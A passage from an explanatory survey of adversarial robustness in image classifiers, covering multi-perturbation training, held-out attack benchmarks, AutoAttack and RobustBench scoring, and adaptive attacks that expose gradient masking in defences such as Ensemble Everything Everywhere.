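| both, "max" | 61.1% | 64.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes alone, but its accuracy fell by almost 55 percentage points when the attacker could also use ℓ1 changes. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since gradient-based ℓ1 attacks were stronger than gradient-free ones on CIFAR-10. Robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, as the ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes.

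Separate networks reached at best 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes and 66.2% against ℓ1 changes. If there were no conflict between the two, one network could therefore reach 66.2% against the worst of both. The "max" network came within about 5 points of that, so most of the ℓ∞-trained network's losses came from what its training left out, not from an unavoidable conflict like the one in Theorem 1. Results on MNIST were worse, partly because training against several kinds of change there produced the threshold filters that mask gradients.

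The results for rotations and shifts were similar. The ℓ∞-trained network had 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either an ℓ∞ change or a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to 3 pixels. The "max" method raised this to 65.7%. The attack on rotations and shifts used no gradients and tried every combination on a grid. It searched a different set of changes from PGD, so its beating PGD is not by itself evidence of gradient masking.

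Recent methods still lose a lot of accuracy on harder datasets, even when they train on every kind of change they are tested on. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each image. Against the worst of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, it reached 18.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 15.9% and 37.5% for the better of two earlier methods. Its accuracy on unaltered images from the ImageNet subset was 73.6%.

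Papers define "union" accuracy differently, so their figures aren't always comparable. The term usually means accuracy against the worst of several attacks, and *S2O* (2026) notes that this can't exceed the lowest accuracy for any single kind of change. But *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network would score 16.4% by the usual definition and 44.9% by averaging.

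### Attacks that mix kinds of change

An attacker can combine two kinds of change in one image. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use a fraction β of the limit for one kind and 1 − β of the limit for the other. With β at one third, for example, the attacker could rotate an image by up to 10 degrees, shift it by up to 1 pixel and add ℓ∞ noise up to two thirds of its limit. The attack tries random rotations and shifts, runs an ℓ∞ attack on each result, and keeps the image on which the model does worst.

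| Images | Kinds of change | Attacker chooses one | Attacker can mix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

All three networks had trained with the "max" method on both kinds of change in the mixtures. They lost accuracy because their training had not included the mixtures themselves.

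Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise helped the attacker least, as theory predicts. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that, for a linear classifier, mixing the two is no stronger than choosing one, because the harm from each kind of noise is proportional to its budget. If the full ℓ∞ budget lowers the correct class's score by 6 and the full ℓ1 budget lowers it by 4, half of each lowers it by 5, so the attacker does better with ℓ∞ noise alone. Their network still lost 3 points, perhaps because real networks are only roughly linear near an image.

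Rotations don't follow this proportional rule. In the statistical model, moving the strong input even a short distance can do much of the possible harm, which leaves part of the attack's budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in this model, mixing rotations with noise is strictly stronger than using either alone against linear classifiers that give the strong input the most weight.

### Attacks held back from training

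Developers can train only on changes they have thought of. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that developers are asked not to train on. The six attacks are ℓ1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the compressed form of a JPEG file, artificial fog, artificial snow, and a textured pattern called Gabor noise. All six use gradients. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes to make the model choose a particular wrong label. Light snow adjusted this way does more damage than heavy random snow.

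Kang and colleagues score a network against each attack by adding up its accuracy at six strengths of the attack, dividing by the total for networks trained directly against that attack, and multiplying by 100. They use this score because raw accuracy would be hard to compare across such different attacks. A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate under the attack as networks trained for it. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the table shows some of the results. The radii are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

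| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training helped against attacks not used in training, tripling the score in some cases. But beyond a radius of 8, stronger ℓ∞ training raised the ℓ∞ score while lowering the score on these unseen attacks. Between radii of 4 and 32, accuracy on unaltered images fell by about a sixth and the score on unseen attacks fell by a quarter, so the general loss of accuracy explains only part of the decline. The network with the best ℓ∞ score was one of the worse networks against unseen attacks.

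In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison of 16 defended networks on CIFAR-10. They used nine types of attack, including ℓp noise, colour shifts and spatial distortions, and tested each at 20 strengths. None of the networks had trained on all of these attacks. The benchmark's score also divides a network's accuracy against an attack by the accuracy of a network trained directly on that attack.

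The best average score was 67.8 out of 100. When each network was scored on its worst attack, the best score was only 3.3, so every network did worse than random guessing on at least one attack. The network with the best average score had trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with extra data, while the network with the best worst-case score had trained on changes limited by a measure of visual similarity. Spatial distortions were the hardest to resist. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became weaker against elastic warping.

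The benchmark admits only networks that have nonzero gradients and classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop. These rules exclude several common causes of gradient masking, so the low scores are more likely due to attacks that training didn't cover. Some of these attacks differed from the training attacks only in strength. The benchmark uses 20 strengths per attack type, so a network trained on small ℓ2 changes also faced larger ℓ2 changes, and the worst-case score combines the effects of new attack types and greater strengths.

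### Adding attacks one at a time

A developer could respond to each new attack by training the existing model on it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of change in turn. The spatial attack, StAdv, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Each row of the table shows the model after training on one more attack.

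| Latest training | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Colour | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| then spatial | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| then ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| then colour | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

After three rounds of repairs, the network was almost as vulnerable to the worst attack as before. Training on ℓ∞ changes restored the lost ℓ2 robustness but removed most of the spatial robustness. When the developer kept training on the worst of all the attacks known so far, the final worst-case accuracy was 36.0%. Training from scratch on all four attacks gave 37.4% but took 61 hours, compared with about 9 hours for the original ℓ2 training.

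Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on how far an attack can move a network's logits. They proved that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the logits, plus a small term for sampling error. With this penalty, the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy under the unseen spatial attack rose from 2.1% to 48.2%. The theorem doesn't guarantee such a gain, because the limit depends partly on how far the unseen attack can move the logits, which the developer cannot measure in advance.

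The gain was smaller in a wider test that used half the penalty and twelve kinds of attack. Accuracy against the worst of them rose from 0.1% to 5.9%. Dai and colleagues measured spatial robustness with a 20-step attack. A gradient-free search over the same spatial changes would help rule out gradient masking as a partial cause of the improvement.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied 21 attacks, 18 of which used changes such as fog, blur and whirlpool distortion. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes, trained it further on one attack at a time, and recorded how its accuracy changed under the others. Training on ℓp noise helped against most of the other types of attack, but training on most of those types reduced ℓp robustness. Over all pairs of attacks, the total losses exceeded the total gains.

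Switching rapidly between attacks worked much better. Wang and colleagues' method picks one attack for each update, favouring those that have recently improved robustness and those it has seldom tried. It raised average accuracy under attack from 33.5% to 51.8%. Choosing attacks at random gave 51.4%, and the difference is within the variation between runs, so most of the improvement came from including the attacks in training. A method that computes every attack for every update reached 52.1%, but took about 13 hours instead of 40 minutes. These averages count each ℓp attack six times as heavily as each of the others, and they can hide an attack that still succeeds almost every time.

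### Uneven gains in network security

The same unevenness appears outside image classification. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested 15 models that classify network traffic records as normal or malicious. Eight attacks altered malicious records to make them look normal. Alatawi built all the altered records against one neural network, then tried them on the other models.

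Adversarial training reduced the success rate of PGD to 5% and of FGSM to 3%. But ZOO, a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from queries, still succeeded 44% of the time, and an ℓ∞ version of the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 39% of the time. Training also substantially reduced the success of HopSkipJump, which is gradient-free, so whether an attack uses gradients doesn't by itself explain how well the training held against it.

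Ensembles resisted a different set of attacks. An ensemble without adversarial training cut the success rate of the ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack to 9%, but PGD still succeeded 98% of the time. No attack succeeded against an adversarially trained ensemble of decision trees except ZOO, which succeeded 27% of the time.

All eight attacks supplied examples for training, unlike the held-out attacks in ImageNet-UA. Those examples came from a fixed collection, and Alatawi did not generate new ones against the retrained models, so the low success rates may not hold against an attacker who does. Alatawi also altered the numerical features of each record rather than the network packets, so some of the changes may be impossible to make in real traffic. The eight attacks differ in how they search and in what they change, so these success rates alone aren't enough to tell whether ZOO did better because of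 its search or because its changes were harder to learn from the training examples.

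## How is a mixed suite of attacks built and scored?

Different attacks succeed on different inputs, so evaluators often run several and combine the results. AutoAttack, the suite that exposed the unstable TRADES models, is the standard choice for image classifiers. Croce and Hein built it in 2020 from three gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack, all with fixed settings.

### Four attacks and no tuning

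The last column of the table counts forward and backward passes through the model for an image that survives the whole attack.

| Attack | Uses gradients? | Budget per image | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | yes | one run of 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | yes | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | yes | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | 2,700 |
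| Square Attack | no | one run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so the evaluator has nothing to tune and scores are comparable between papers. Croce and Hein found that even developers who tried to follow published advice on testing defences could overestimate robustness. One reason is that PGD needs a step size, and the best one varies from model to model. Developers usually test their own defences, and they have little incentive to look for the attack settings that lower their scores most. Fixed settings can't suit every model, though, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

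The suite combines attacks that search in different ways, so that when one fails badly on a model, another is likely to work. It uses the targeted version of FAB partly to save computation. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the targeted version compares the correct class with a single alternative.

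### Worst-case and average scores

Suppose a model correctly classifies all ten images in a test set. Attack A makes the model misclassify images 1 to 4, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 6. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is also 60%. Worst-case scoring counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Only images 7 to 10 meet that standard, so the score is 40%, which is a tighter upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

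If we add a weak attack C that breaks only image 1, accuracy under C is 90%, so the average rises to 70% even though the model hasn't changed. The worst-case score, which an added attack can lower but never raise, stays at 40%.

The average accuracy across attacks can be far higher than the worst-case score. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 network that was trained with a penalty on its input gradients. Its accuracy under the four attacks was 2.1%, 0.5%, 58.1% and 71.4%, an average of 33%, but its worst-case score was 0.3%.

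In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) list averaging over attacks among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. They do average over ordinary image damage such as blur, because nobody chooses that damage to make the model fail. *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models face changes under several distance measures.

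Worst-case scoring needs more care when the model is random. Suppose a model mislabels any given image in 5% of runs, even without an attack. If an evaluator runs each image 20 times and counts a single error as a success, about 64% of images will be counted as successfully attacked. Croce and Hein avoided this by choosing, for each image, the adversarial example that the model misclassified most often in five runs. They then reported average accuracy over the runs.

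### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a model whose developers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which left 52.81% accuracy, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. Accuracy also fell for all nine randomised models Croce and Hein tested, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

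Ordinary adversarial training held up fairly well. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost 3 points of accuracy, and Croce and Hein note that the most robust defences were all variations on that method. But several of the worst drops were also in defences that their developers presented as adversarial training. Five CIFAR-10 networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, "bilateral" training or "sensible" adversarial learning had published accuracies of 57% to 69% under attack, which AutoAttack reduced to between 27% and 37%.

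Gradient-free search revealed little of the weakness in those five networks. Square Attack alone left accuracy at 59% to 67%, never more than 2 points below the published figure, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss left it at 30% to 38%. An evaluator who used PGD and then Square Attack would have seen roughly matching results, even though both overestimated robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

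Nobody knows how far most of these scores are from the true robust accuracy, but one MNIST model has been proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its published accuracy under attack was 96.38%, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, so the suite missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of images. The gradient-free Square Attack was essential to this result. It alone reduced accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 94.88%.

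### Every kind of attack fails somewhere

The four CIFAR-10 models below show how differently the parts of the suite can behave. The k-winners-take-all network has the jagged loss, and the level-set network, from Atzmon and colleagues, had a cross-entropy gradient that was almost all zeros. JEM-10 makes small random adjustments to each image before classifying it.

| | Mądry and colleagues | k-winners-take-all | Level-set network | JEM-10 |
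|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.1% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 91.0% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 40.0% | 79.7% | 11.7% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 44.3% | 32.3% | 41.2% | 15.9% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 79.3% | 40.7% | 63.1% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 20.4% | 48.0% | 79.3% |
| AutoAttack | 44.0% | 18.5% | 40.2% | 9.9% |
| Published figure | 47.0% | 52.4% | 43.2% | 47.6% |

For k-winners-take-all, the gradient-free attack was by far the strongest, and FAB did not break a single image. People who recommend gradient-free tests usually have this pattern in mind. Square Attack also beat cross-entropy Auto-PGD on the level-set network, where Auto-PGD barely lowered accuracy. But changing the loss function made Auto-PGD stronger than Square Attack, so the cross-entropy loss caused the failure, not gradient-based search itself.

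The gradient-free Square Attack failed on JEM-10. Croce and Hein generated the adversarial examples on JEM-0, a nearly deterministic version of the model, and reused them on JEM-10. Square Attack also did poorly on JEM-0 itself, leaving 73.1% accuracy compared with 7.2% for cross-entropy Auto-PGD, so the reuse alone does not explain its failure. FAB has particular difficulty with randomised models because it stops just past the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct classification.

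For each attack, Croce and Hein measured the largest gap between its result and that of the best attack on the same model, across the 49 deterministic models. The gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. This last attack is therefore the best choice for an evaluator who can run only one, but its largest gap was on k-winners-take-all, where only Square Attack revealed how weak the defence was.

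Combining attacks with similar scores can lower accuracy further, because each may cause the network to misclassify different images. One of the "bilateral" networks kept 29.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and 29.1% under FAB, but 26.9% under the whole suite.

### RobustBench

AutoAttack soon became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking. RobustBench evaluates CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and ImageNet models at 4/255, and ranks models separately for ℓ2 changes. It runs AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence, each on only the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. This gives the same worst-case score as running every attack on every image, with much less computation.

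Croce and colleagues restrict entry to RobustBench in the same way as MultiRobustBench, excluding models with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop. These rules would exclude JEM-10. They argue that defences which break the rules mostly make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. The restrictions make the scores more trustworthy, but AutoAttack's record on RobustBench is weak evidence of how it would do on the excluded models.

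A second column gives the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. In 2021 the two columns were almost identical for the top models. AutoAttack left the leading CIFAR-10 model with 66.58% accuracy, and an additional attack reduced this to 66.56%. The RobustBench website, which covers more than 120 models, describes AutoAttack and attacks adapted to a particular defence as complementary.

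Progress on the ranking has been slow. *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a later copy of the CIFAR-10 table, with results from 2024. The top model, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, had 71.07% robust accuracy, 4.5 points above the 2021 leader.

Some critics doubt that the ranking is relevant to real attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors could spot almost all of AutoAttack's adversarial examples at 8/255, so few such attacks would succeed in practice. This is a fair objection to using the score to predict how real attacks would fare, but it doesn't affect the score as a bound on robustness within the ball. AutoAttack also never tries to avoid detection, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector would try to evade it.

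### Choosing the attacks automatically

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by judgement. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) instead used a program, AutoAE, to choose them. It starts with an empty suite and repeatedly adds whichever attack breaks the most additional images per step of computation.

Suppose attack A from the ten-image example needs 100 steps and attack B needs 50. Each breaks four images, so B comes first, at 0.08 images per step. A then adds only images 1 and 2, because B has already broken 3 and 4, so A's rate falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The number of new images an attack adds never rises as the suite grows. Because of this, the suite's success rate on the defence and images used to build it is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best that any suite from the same pool could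 achieve with the same number of steps.

Liu and colleagues built their suites from 11 attacks, using two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that ranked only 49th and 14th on RobustBench. They ran the suites unchanged on 45 defences from the top of RobustBench's rankings and got a lower robust accuracy than the best known figure for 29 of them. Of these 29 reductions, 22 were under 0.1 points. The largest were 3.3 points on a CIFAR-10 model tested under ℓ2 changes and 1.4 points on an ImageNet model. This is good evidence that AutoAttack was already close to the limit of what gradient-based attacks could do on most of these models.

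However, Liu and colleagues report that the top CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 66.5% under the general suite to 46.3% under a suite built specifically against that model. If that is right, the best-known figure was about 20 points too high. The result needs confirmation because the suite drew on the same 11 attacks, and later tests with other attacks found no comparable gap on a network from the same developers.

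### Comparing attacks at every radius

A score at a single radius can hide differences between attacks, so *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks by the smallest adversarial change each one finds for each image. It tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, and a selection of these on ImageNet, with at most 2,000 passes per image. It scores each attack on the best adversarial example found during the search, even if the attack returns a worse one at the end.

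Each attack gets an optimality score:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

Here ρ is accuracy on unaltered images, and *A* is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius for the attack being scored. *A*\* is the same area using the most effective attack in the pool for each image, and ε₀ is the radius at which that combination makes the model misclassify every image.

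Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack finds for them have sizes 2 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4. Accuracy is 100% up to a radius of 2 and 50% from there to 4, so the area *A*\* is 3. If one attack finds changes of sizes 3 and 4, its area is 3.5, and its optimality is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 50%. At a fixed radius of 3, that attack and the combination would both leave 50% accuracy, so a test at that radius alone would not distinguish them.

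The targeted version of Auto-PGD did best under ℓ∞ changes, with an optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100%, which is an argument for combining them. Cinà and colleagues also found that two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do, so readers can't judge how strong a test was from the name "Auto-PGD" alone. Under ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97%, while the original code scored 39.1%. The library used the DLR loss by default, and the original used cross-entropy. Under ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, a third version scored 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original, because it restarted five times and used up its budget.

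Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined the two ideas. They used a rule much like AutoAE's to build suites with high optimality at budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They built the suites on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. The table compares the largest suites with AutoAttack on those 13.

| Kind of change | Models on which the new suite's optimality was at least as good | Models on which it was at least as strong at the standard radius | Average change in robust accuracy at that radius |
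|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack remains slightly better at testing ℓ∞ robustness at one radius, which is what it is usually used for, but it is weaker elsewhere. Under ℓ2 changes, it reduced one ImageNet model's accuracy to 20.3%, while the new suite reduced it to 15.5%.

The radius also affects the ranking of defences. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten radii. Under ℓ2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. They found only one pair that changed order beyond the standard ℓ∞ radius, so most of the movement under ℓ∞ must come from smaller radii, where accuracy on unaltered images matters more.

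They suggest that developers can reject a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more passes can only lower the new curve. This reasoning holds within the suite, but the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound. If that defence masks its gradients, a different attack could reverse the comparison.

### Unequal budgets

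When every attack fails on an image, AutoAttack uses about 4,700 passes for its three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 for Square Attack. The totals are similar, but each pass gives a gradient-free attack much less information. Extra queries can also make a large difference on one model and almost none on another.

| Model | Queries per image | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 5,000 | 88.6% |
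| | up to 1,000,000 | 88.3% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 20.4% |
| | up to 100,000 | 8.0% |

The last figure comes from only 500 images, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. AutoAttack's score of 18.5% for k-winners-take-all was therefore more than twice the true figure. An evaluator can detect this problem by increasing the query budget until the score stops falling. Without that check, a higher accuracy under Square Attack than under PGD may mean only that Square Attack ran out of queries.

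Larger budgets and extra attacks add the most computation when the model is robust, because nearly all the computation goes to images that no attack will break. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack used fewer than 200 passes per image on models with no robustness, but 7,566 on one that kept 77.1% accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 model with 60% robust accuracy, the full test set of 10,000 images takes almost 60 million passes, and a second run of Square Attack would add another 30 million. Changing the suite used for a public ranking also means re-testing every model already on the list. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack only if a new standard attack consistently does better with a similar amount of computation.

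The newer suites save computation partly by leaving out gradient-free attacks. AutoAE, AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* all draw on pools of gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their suites cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. Adding Square Attack to the pool might not be enough. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for example, the other attacks added almost nothing to Auto-PGD with the targeted loss. A rule that chooses attacks by how many images they break per pass, applied to models like that one, would probably never select a 5,000-query attack. The resulting suite would be efficient on most adversarially trained models but would miss the weakness of k-winners-take-all.

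## When can a defence pass a standard suite and still fail?

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks in the same way on every model, so a defence can pass by obstructing each of them, even though the suite includes both gradient-based and gradient-free search. Evaluators therefore also use adaptive attacks, which Athalye and colleagues define as attacks built after the defence has been fully specified. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker must account for the new version.

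### A defence with readable gradients

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each and feeds them all to one network. Small extra classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, and each produces its own logits. A rule called CrossMax combines them:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
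2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, output the *k*th-highest score across the layers. The released code uses the third-highest.

Suppose CrossMax combines three layers by taking the second-highest score for each class. Two layers score "cat" above "dog", by 5 to 3 and by 4 to 3. An attacker has made the third score "dog" above "cat", by 20 to 0. Averaging the logits would give "dog" 8.7 and "cat" 3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, and its output is 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so one corrupted layer can't decide the answer. But the score for "dog" comes from the second layer alone. A small rise in the first layer's logit for "dog" doesn't change that score, so an attacker following the gradient has no reason to pursue it.

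*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. It also gave a less usual kind of evidence. Starting from a plain grey image and following the gradient towards a class produced recognisable features of that class. The paper presents such human-interpretable attacks as a side effect of robustness. Many robust models do behave this way, and gradients that can produce these features from a plain image seem useful for an attack.

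Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the input space and saw extremely large spikes. Holding the defence's random choices fixed removed most of the spikes, and averaging over many random choices left only small ones. On Zimmermann and colleagues' test with planted adversarial examples, the original attack used by the defence's developers succeeded on only 60% of images, below the 95% needed to pass.

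They then built a stronger attack in stages, using models trained with the developers' code. Each PGD row in the table adds something to the attack in the row above.

| Attack, with a limit of 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages the logits instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
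| Average the gradients over the defence's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Tune the loss, the number of steps and the amount of averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a similarly adapted Auto-PGD left 10.9% and 13.6%. These figures come from only 100 images, so they could be off by several points, but the gap from AutoAttack's figures is far larger.

The adaptive attack used existing gradient-based techniques throughout. Its biggest gain on CIFAR-10 came from recognising that CrossMax was blocking the search for adversarial examples. The attackers removed CrossMax during the search, then tested the examples they found on the full defence.

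The first version of their attack had a serious bug. It ran in several stages and measured each stage's limit from the previous stage's output, so the total change could grow by 8/255 at every stage. Fort (2025), one of the defence's developers, reported changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the limit, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort also argued that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attackers respect the limit, and that the changes that succeed often make sense to a human viewer. The corrected results support the first claim only weakly, since 11% is more than an undefended network would keep but far less than 62%. On the second claim, Zhang and colleagues found that some but not all of the changes were interpretable. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

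### Blocking both families at once

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced strong gradient masking without rounding or any other non-differentiable step. They placed a small denoising network, or front end, before an ordinary classifier. The front end has a skip connection, which carries the input past the intermediate layers and usually helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, at a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The trained front end barely changed the images, and accuracy without an attack stayed the same.

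They also built random ensembles, in which one of three networks, chosen at random, answers each query. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The last attack computes gradients without the front end.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
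| Random ensemble of three | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Random ensemble of three with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end alone stopped PGD but not Square Attack, the random ensemble alone stopped Square Attack but not PGD, and the two together stopped both. The combined defence kept 70% accuracy against AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks for randomized models followed by Square Attack, and 64% against a gradient-free version of PGD that estimates gradients from the model's scores.

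Randomness hampers Square Attack because the attack compares scores from successive queries. Suppose the three networks give the correct class margins of 2, 5 and 8 on the same image, and a well-placed square would lower each margin by 0.5. If the second network sets the current best score of 5 and the third handles the next query, the new score is 7.5 and the attack rejects a useful change. If the first network handles that query instead, the score is near 2 and the attack accepts almost any change, including one that raises the margin. Averaging the scores from many queries per change would help, but the attack would need many times more queries.

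Gradient-based attacks work better against randomness. Plain PGD succeeded against the ordinary ensemble because its three networks shared an architecture, and the same changes fooled all of them. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three different architectures, accuracy was about 65% under plain PGD but between 29% and 47% under AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random choices. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also shows ImageNet photographs on which Auto-PGD fooled neither member of a random pair, while ARC, an attack written for ensembles, fooled both.

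The bypass works because the front end's output is almost the same as its input, so the attacker can ignore the front end and take the gradient of the classifier alone. A function can stay close to its input and still have a misleading slope, like the rippled function *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*) in the earlier example.

Adding the front end to an adversarially trained classifier made the standard results even more misleading. In the next table, the suite's attacks run in sequence, and the last column shows accuracy when the attacker runs Auto-PGD on the classifiers alone and transfers the results.

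| CIFAR-10 model with front end | All gradient-based attacks in the suite | With Square Attack added | Transfer from the classifiers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained at 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble, trained at 2/255 | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| One network, trained at 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Random ensemble, trained at 8/255 | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

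For single networks, the large drop in accuracy under Square Attack is a clear sign of gradient masking. The random ensembles don't show this sign, because Square Attack lowers their accuracy almost no further. Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks both leave it at around 91%, about 20 points above the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. Adversarial training still provided some real protection. The ensemble trained at 8/255 kept 45.2% accuracy under transfer, whereas the bypass attack reduced the ensemble of ordinary classifiers to 3%.

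RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one. AutoAttack then prints a warning suggesting its version for randomized models, which leaves out Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues call this warning easy to miss. A model can also be randomized by accident if its developer forgets to switch off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network.

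### Defences that clean the image first

Purification defences try to remove an attacker's changes from an image before classifying it. Many use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic images over many small steps. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds enough random noise to mask small changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

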